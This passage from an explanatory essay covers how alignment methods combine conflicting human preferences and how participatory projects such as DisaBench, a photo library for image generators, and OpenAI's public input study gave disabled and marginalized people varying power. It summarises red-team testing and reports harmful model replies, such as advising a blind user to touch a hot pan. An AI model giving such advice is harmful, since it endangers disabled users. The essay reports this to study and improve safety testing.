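Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each reply by the lowest 1% of its range did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Judging replies this way could also protect five people who can't use an answer, without anyone having to identify them as a group. But the researchers warn that catering to whoever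 has the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

#### Giving people different answers

Personalization comes out best in the table. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) compares training on pooled preferences to making shoes in a single size. She argues that personalization can serve people with minority preferences much better without serving the majority worse, and cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark of personalized tasks.

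Personalization requires information about each user. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) used a 57-item questionnaire that scores how much a person cares about 19 values, such as security or achievement. For each request, the system multiplies the person's score for each value by that value's relevance to the request, then tells the model to follow the top two. This matched people's values better than giving the model either their age, gender, politics and ethnicity or their entire value profile. The improvement varied between users, and values such as power and achievement were the hardest to build in. Users also have to complete the 57 items first, which Derek couldn't do without a lot of help.

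A middle course is to personalize by group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that its guarantee holds separately for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. Overlap matters because a deaf migrant over 70 belongs to several groups, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them too small to train on. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that its best fixed choice would have given it (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28).

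The developer must list the groups before training and know which ones a user belongs to. The margin of error also depends on how many members of each group take part. To serve a 1% group as accurately as a 20% group, the developer needs 20 times as many comparisons in total, or must heavily over-sample the smaller group.

Few of these methods are ready to adopt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that work on personalization, Nash learning and MaxMin-RLHF makes the choice of rule for combining answers more explicit, but that some of this work isn't yet settled practice.

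### Who decides what a group is?

Each method that protects groups needs a way to identify them. A developer can name the groups in advance, as in jury learning, or use software such as Polis to identify them from people's answers.

Members of a named group may not share many opinions. Ali and colleagues measured how much people in the same group agreed about which replies were toxic, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Disabled people also disagree among themselves, so a single reward model for "disabled users" would repeat the problem of the mythical user on a smaller scale.

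Software that discovers groups avoids these assumptions, but it needs enough answers to find a pattern. MaxMin-RLHF sorted its annotators correctly, but they were two groups of equal size, simulated by prompting GPT-4. A group of ten people who each answered a few questions, some inconsistently because they were tired, would be much harder to distinguish from random variation.

A developer could list groups known to have been left out in the past, recruit enough people from each to measure their views, and then check whether the software finds any other groups. Disabled people's organizations should help write the list, because they are more likely to know that people who use symbols and people who use screen readers need separate entries.

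### Should twenty people have a veto?

If the 20 disabled voters had formed their own group, they could have blocked a statement that 90% of the other 980 accepted. That seems right for a rule about sending disabled people to their carers. But group-aware consensus would give the same power to 20 people who rejected "The AI should not mock disabled people," if the software put them in their own group.

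Giving larger groups more weight doesn't solve this. If each group's approval were weighted by its size, the statement about carers would score about 0.85 even with the 20 people in a separate group, and they would be powerless again.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for starting with a non-negotiable floor, even though this rules out many preferences that people actually have. Such a floor would settle the vote on mockery but not the one on carers, because many kind people would include the statement about carers in it.

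The 20 votes might be better used as a warning. If nearly everyone in a listed group rejects a statement, the developer would suspend it and find out why before deciding. Twenty people who reject the rule about carers could then explain what it is like to be sent to one. A group that rejects the rule against mockery would also be heard, though it would probably lose. This takes the developer some time, and it only works if someone has recorded which voters belong to the group.

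### When small groups want different things

Suppose a chatbot can explain a bus route with pictures or in plain text. People with intellectual disabilities would rate the pictures 8 and the text 3. Blind people, whose software has to read out a description of every picture, would rate the pictures 2 and the text 7. Both options total 10. Maximizing the worst-off group's reward favours the text, because its lowest rating is 3 and the pictures' lowest is 2, though one point seems too small a difference to decide the choice. If the rule allows a mixture, the model shows pictures 40% of the time and both groups average 5, but each person gets an explanation they can use on some days and one they can barely use on others.

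Personalization solves this conflict, but it can't solve conflicts over what a chatbot tells other people, such as whether it should recommend a specialized residence for an autistic man who hits his head. The man may never see the conversation, so his settings wouldn't affect the answer. A formula can record how many people hold each view, but whoever picks the formula is taking a side. It would be more honest to take the question to a meeting like the one the Scottish jurors held and publish the reasons for the decision.

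### The answer people get before anyone knows them

Personalized systems also need a default for new users, people without accounts, and anyone who doesn't want a company to know they are disabled. Gârbacea wants every personalized model to keep the same safety limits, partly because personalization can trap people in their existing views or help a system manipulate them. Someone has to choose those limits for everyone, so the problem of combining answers comes back. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that predicting what one user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in the population.

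However, defaults don't have to follow the majority. In the example, if the default is a short answer, the 95 who prefer a long one can type "tell me more" and have it in a few seconds. If the default is a long answer, the five who can't read it may also be unable to ask for anything else, which could leave them with nothing. When people differ in how easily they can change a setting, a developer has good reason to choose the default that suits those who will find it hardest to change.

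## Do community-led projects give people power over the system?

In most of the projects described so far, researchers or developers chose the question, the formula for combining the answers and the default. In a few others, disabled or other marginalized people made some of these choices. Some had a veto over what a test counted as harm. Others chose the photographs for a dataset, or debated whether AI belonged in their healthcare. There is no public evidence that any of these projects changed how a company trained a deployed model, although the companies that ran some of them may have used the findings internally.

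In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on public involvement in rebuilding cities, published a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs for grading such projects. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, where officials hold meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. People hear about a plan, give their opinion of it, or join a committee that officials can overrule. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where people share the decisions, make most of them, or run the whole programme.

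Giving a whole project a single grade can mislead, because people may control only one part of it. If a developer let Derek choose every symbol on the drum-kit cards but ignored his answers, Derek would have citizen control of the cards and no power over the chatbot.

### A veto over what counts as harm

In 2023 Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled people found language models' replies subtly offensive and reductive, according to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a paper on disability and privacy in chatbots. These focus groups were consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but three Microsoft employees later drew on the stereotypes they identified to build a test of how language models treat disabled people (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, *DisaBench*, 2026).

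The project started with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and with five online workshops for more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Each workshop lasted an hour and had about 20 participants, so each person had at most three minutes to speak on average.

The participants still told the testers a lot. For instance, they had noticed that a model is more likely to reason in a discriminatory way when the question seems to come from an employer or policymaker than when a disabled person asks about themselves. The housing officer who asks a chatbot whether Derek could manage a flat would be a user like the employer or policymaker.

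Disabled contributors and testers then refined a list of harms over five working sessions. The contributors could veto any proposed harm they didn't recognize as meaningful, however easy it was to measure. They couldn't force a harm onto the list, because the testers also had to be able to observe it in models' replies. That rule is reasonable for a test, but it gave the contributors more power to remove harms than to add them.

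The final list has 12 categories, several of which are rare in ordinary safety tests. These include pity, advice to hide one's disability, and "digital strain", meaning replies so long or badly laid out that they overload people who process information differently. Kim and colleagues wrote 175 prompts and tested them on three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Microsoft's own Phi-4. Some prompts were hostile, but nearly half were everyday questions that a disabled person might ask. One model advised a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Another prompt came from a user who felt unsafe leaving the house and asked for everything that could go wrong outdoors, and the reply was a full list.

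About 14% of the replies to everyday questions were harmful. Kim and colleagues also ran two automatic filters on the replies, and these caught only 1% and 2% of the harmful ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since such filters look for things like hate and threats, which few of the harmful replies contained. But a company that relied on them would have concluded that its model treated disabled people well.

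### Who broke the ties?

Four annotators with lived experience of disability labelled the replies, including people who had designed the test. Two of them independently marked each of the 525 replies as harmful or safe, and they agreed on about 73%. Because most replies were safe, the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, the statistic from the stroke study, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

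The published totals imply that about 26.4% of the labels were "harmful". Two annotators who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 0.264² + 0.736² ≈ 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.73 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.31, which matches the average that Kim and colleagues report. Kappas for individual pairs of annotators ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

Annotators agreed most about physical danger and stereotypes. Kappa was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, which means ignoring a disability when it matters. Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people really disagree about these harms, since the same instructions produced agreement in other categories. That fits with Indian and American participants disagreeing about whether "It's amazing how positive you are!" was an insult. But the pity category had only 11 prompts, and annotators would also disagree if "pity" were harder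 to define than "burned hand".

The annotators disagreed on 143 replies, or 27%. A fifth rater, an expert in red teaming who had no lived experience of disability, settled these by marking 57 as harmful and 86 as safe. The effect on the results was large. The annotators had agreed that about 67 replies were harmful, so the fifth rater's verdicts brought the total to 124 and decided nearly half of it. The choice of rule for breaking ties could have given very different answers:

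| Rule | Replies counted as harmful | Share of all 525 |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators must see harm | 67 | 13% |
| The fifth rater decides | 124 | 24% |
| One annotator's objection is enough | 210 | 40% |

DisaBench used an outsider as a fifth rater to break ties. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this rater noticed fewer of the subtle harms than annotators whose own experience matched the category, so the tie-breaks probably moved the results back toward the kind of safety testing that DisaBench was meant to improve on. A blind annotator and an autistic one may disagree about a reply, and a fifth rater who was blind or autistic could seem to be taking sides. It would also be wrong to let a single objection always decide the result. Still, a person with the disability in question could have broken each tie, or the team could have reported the disputed replies as disputed. People outside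 the team can't try other rules, because the team is withholding the annotations to protect the annotators' privacy.

The team had no Deaf or hard-of-hearing members, and relied on workshop participants and published research for those categories. The annotators' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but Kim and colleagues don't mention intellectual disability. An employee network also excludes anyone without a job. The models' replies about vision were harmful 37% of the time, compared with 18% for replies about neurodiversity and learning. Perhaps the models really are better on neurodiversity and learning, or perhaps the people who would have noticed the faults weren't included.

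Kim and colleagues also admit that, as employees of an AI developer, they might prefer harms that the company can easily fix. They plan to release the prompts and replies and to build the test into an open-source red-teaming tool. They don't report that any company has retrained a model because of it.

### Four hundred photographs

Another Microsoft team gave three disabled people's organizations more control. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Library Creator, a tool that helps an organization collect photographs showing its members as they want others to see them. Two of the organizations were in Kenya, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature. The third was American, for people with dwarfism.

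Microsoft found the organizations through its own connections. It chose these disabilities because image generators had performed especially badly on them in its internal tests. Each organization signed a contract that included payment, and a project lead worked on the library three days a week for three months. People from all three organizations co-authored the paper.

The leads first chose about ten photographs and explained what made each one good. They narrowed these down to a few themes by laying out an imaginary magazine, consulted their members, and collected about 400 pictures. Finally, they rated around 300 AI-generated images from 1 to 5.

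In one of those images, a teacher of short stature stood on a stool at a blackboard. The project lead from Kenya's short-stature organization noticed that the teacher looked like a child in uniform, and that anyone standing on that stool could easily fall off. The stools that the organization's members use fold up and have a second step. Someone of average height might have rated the picture highly just because it included a stool.

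The organizations also chose the words for their communities. The Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature" and the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism". They made their own rules on consent. The lead for people with vision impairments and his members decided to leave out photographs that included strangers, and the American organization avoided asking parents for permission by having adults donate their own childhood pictures. "We are very used to things being decided for us," said the American lead, who called the project life-changing.

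She also said, "I got to decide on behalf of the dwarfism community." The project gave her the power to decide, but it also let her decide for many people she hadn't consulted. Her organization has more than 7,500 members, and she consulted at most 23 board members and committee chairs. The lead for people of short stature consulted 57 of more than 600 members, but no elderly ones. Táíwò's warning about elite capture applies to disabled people's organizations as well as to companies.

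Members of one group can also want different pictures. At one workshop, sixteen people with vision impairments, all living in Nairobi, worried that photographs of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. They also saw that leaving out rural people would be unfair, and the project lead proposed asking them. When he visited, he met blind farmers, whom nobody had thought of, and added "farming" to the library. If he had followed the workshop's first reaction, disabled people in Nairobi would have kept disabled people in rural areas out of the library.

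Microsoft still set the limits. It decided that the project would be about images, how many the library needed, and what form the data would take. The original plan called for five themes, each split into four equal subthemes. The organizations found that "work" needed far more pictures than "graduation", and the researchers let them depart from the plan. The researchers also removed clearly offensive AI images before the leads saw them. This spared people distress, but it meant the ratings didn't cover the worst failures. Thieme and colleagues suggest letting people choose how much of this material to see.

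The organizations had what Arnstein would call delegated power over the photographs, but not over what happens next. Thieme and colleagues think a small, carefully made dataset could help adapt an existing image generator, but they leave testing this to future work.

### The right to refuse AI

Some researchers instead ask communities about what chatbots say. For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind team held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what they wanted from AI systems. *STELA* argued that earlier research had concentrated on how to put values into a model and neglected whose values those should be. It concluded that discussing models' outputs with a community is a good way to learn its views. This was also consultation, since the groups were there to inform the researchers.

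A project can be called "participatory" and still draw on a narrow group of people. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 people kept a diary for two weeks of times when a chatbot's behaviour didn't fit the situation, then designed ways to correct it. The diary is a good idea, but the participants all used chatbots for research, and the team had recruited them through personal academic networks.

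*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) went furthest in letting participants set the agenda. Its researchers recruited 13 women and non-binary people of colour in the Netherlands through community centres and word of mouth. Participants met in two groups, each for four weekly sessions, at a community centre in their own neighbourhood. The researchers provided food and made sure payment wouldn't reduce anyone's benefits.

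In the opening session, the researcher asked participants only about healthcare experiences that had mattered to them, and nobody mentioned AI designs yet. One mother said she had taken her crying child to her doctor, who told her she couldn't just turn up without an appointment. Another doctor sent the child to hospital, where the child spent two weeks with a lung virus. In the second session, the participants turned such experiences into rules for healthcare, including that doctors should listen instead of always prescribing painkillers. They asked for copies of the rules and talked about a petition.

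The researcher waited until then to ask whether AI should have any role, and "no" was an acceptable answer. One participant wondered why AI would understand her better than her doctor did. Another found it difficult to discuss something she knew nothing about, which is a drawback of starting with people's lives instead of the technology. The researcher had to give an example, a tool for predicting heart disease, before the discussion could go on.

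Five municipal policy workers came to the last session to help write guidelines on AI in healthcare. The participants wanted to talk about why healthcare was failing them, so the session produced no guidelines. Some of the officials were frustrated by how little the participants knew about AI. The participants recorded the officials' answers and asked for their contact details. One participant complained that "the people responsible for this do not dare to come here."

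*AI From the Margins* treats the lack of guidelines as a result in itself, because the session showed how differently the two sides saw the problem. That is partly fair, but if a session succeeds whether or not it produces anything, it is hard to say what would count as failure. The participants had a great deal of power over the conversation but none over an AI system, because the heart-disease tool was only an example.

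### What OpenAI did with the public's proposals

In OpenAI's 2025 study, people ranked replies chosen by the company. The study was not community-led, but it has a clearer route to a deployed model than any of the projects above, because OpenAI used the answers to propose changes to the Model Spec.

To find those proposals, OpenAI had a model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, then looked at where its rankings differed from the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of OpenAI's proposals would only clarify what the Model Spec already meant, while others would change a principle. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to more fundamental rules.

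Internal reviewers then assessed the proposals, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, other changes under way, and risks that participants hadn't considered, such as mass manipulation. Participants took no part in this review, and OpenAI never checked the final proposals with them.

One adopted change clarified the rule on political writing. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the traits of a person or group. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the topic, politician or party.

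Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because it thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too great (LLMBase, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update*, 2025). It was probably right, since someone ranking four replies to a single request has little reason to think about what a campaign could do with millions of tailored messages.

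OpenAI deferred a third proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and product work. A large share of participants supported the proposal, and OwnYourAI notes that it was in line with what OpenAI already intended. In October 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In March 2026 the company shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

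That may also have been the right decision, since OpenAI says participants judged erotica without considering children's safety. But staff, advisers and investors could stop the plan, while participants had no way to object when OpenAI dropped it. Of the three proposals, OpenAI adopted the one that clarified its existing rules, partly adopted the one it already favoured, and refused the one it opposed. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but we would expect this pattern if public input mostly helped a company do what it already wanted. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but the 2025 study was consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

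| Project | What participants controlled | Rung for that part | Effect on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus groups, by Gadiraju and colleagues | Their comments on models' replies | Consultation | None documented; the findings informed DisaBench |
| STELA, by Bergman and colleagues | Their contributions to the discussions | Consultation | None documented |
| DisaBench, by Kim and colleagues | A veto over categories of harm | Partnership | None documented |
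| Community Library Creator, by Thieme and colleagues | Themes, photographs, wording and consent | Delegated power | Left to future work |
| *AI From the Margins* | The agenda and their own rules for healthcare | Delegated power | None; no system was under discussion except as an example |
| 2025 study, by OpenAI | Rankings, explanations and criteria | Consultation | Changes to the Model Spec, which OpenAI uses in training |

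In this small set, the participants with the most control were the furthest from a deployed model.

### Cosmetic, extractive or just limited?

*AI From the Margins* summarizes several critiques of participation in AI projects. Delgado and colleagues found in 2023 that people usually join a project after others have defined the problem and the measure of success, so they can refine a system but not change its purpose. Corbett and colleagues argued that choosing the problem is itself a form of power. Participation is cosmetic when a company uses it to make a finished design look legitimate.

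Participation can also be extractive when people recount painful experiences or give hours of work and get little in return. Sloane and colleagues want long-term partnerships that benefit both sides, in which participants share ownership of the knowledge they produce. Birhane and colleagues argue that the people an AI system harms most should guide it. Thieme and colleagues warn that in red teaming, a company may ask marginalized people to spend their days provoking a model into insulting them.

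By these standards, DisaBench's hour-long workshops look weak. The Community Library Creator looks much better because it paid organizations for months of work and let them keep something useful. But the critics' standards are demanding, and a company that waited until it could offer a full partnership might not consult anyone.

There is evidence that people with only partial influence over a project still find harms that others miss. Without disabled people, Kim and colleagues would have had two filters that caught almost nothing, and Thieme and colleagues would have had a picture of a teacher on a dangerous stool. But finding a harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. A blind man's report of the advice about the hot pan helps the next blind user only if the company changes the model.

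Developers can also reply that they have legal and safety duties they can't hand over. If a chatbot's advice harms somebody, the company can't defend itself by saying a panel approved the wording. Participants may not know about a relevant law, attack or technical limit, and they won't have to answer for the result. These are good reasons for a company to keep the final say over some rules.

A developer's duty to keep a chatbot safe doesn't justify keeping the final say over all its rules. No obvious safety duty requires a chatbot to mention a carer when a user asks the price of a drum kit. The developer could list the rules it must control, such as those on weapons or fraud, and let participants make binding decisions about some of the others. If it refuses a proposal for safety reasons, it could explain why. If it intends to keep control of everything, it should tell people before they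 agree to take part that they are only being consulted.

### Signs of real influence

The most convincing evidence that a project gives people power would be a change that the developer didn't want but made anyway. Few such cases are public, partly because companies seldom publish what they wanted before they asked people. A developer could fix this by writing down its preferred rule before it asks anyone, then publishing that rule with the outcome.

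It would also help if the developer published how many people supported each proposal, who decided on it and why, including for proposals it rejects. The UN committee already expects governments to give such explanations. The developer might explain a decision to Derek in a short conversation with cards.

Participants should also see the result before it is final. A developer could ask them whether a new rule matches what they meant and, separately, whether they accept it. The man who wanted tailored political content might agree that OpenAI understood him and still object to its decision. Few people can tell from a rule's wording how a model will behave, so participants should also see the model's replies from before and after the change.

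The group could write its own tests before training starts. Derek and his friends might supply 20 everyday questions about money, food and travel, and say which replies they would find bossy. If the new model still tells them to ask a carer before ordering a takeaway, it fails by their standard, even if it passes the developer's own tests. The developer should keep some questions out of training so the model can't pass just by memorising the answers.

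Pay shows whether a developer values people's time, and it affects who can take part. Most people can't commit three days a week without it. Payment also has to avoid disrupting people's benefits, as the Dutch researchers recognized, because someone who receives a few hundred pounds could lose far more in support. But a company can pay people generously and still ignore them, so pay alone is weak evidence of influence.

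Finally, participants need a way to appeal when they think the developer has misread or ignored them. An appeal should go to somebody outside the team that made the decision, who can demand a written answer and suspend a disputed rule while the developer reviews it. Disabled people's organizations could help choose that person. Participants should also be able to appeal without writing a letter. Derek might send a photograph of the chatbot's reply with his symbol for "no", and a member of staff would then have to find out what he meant.
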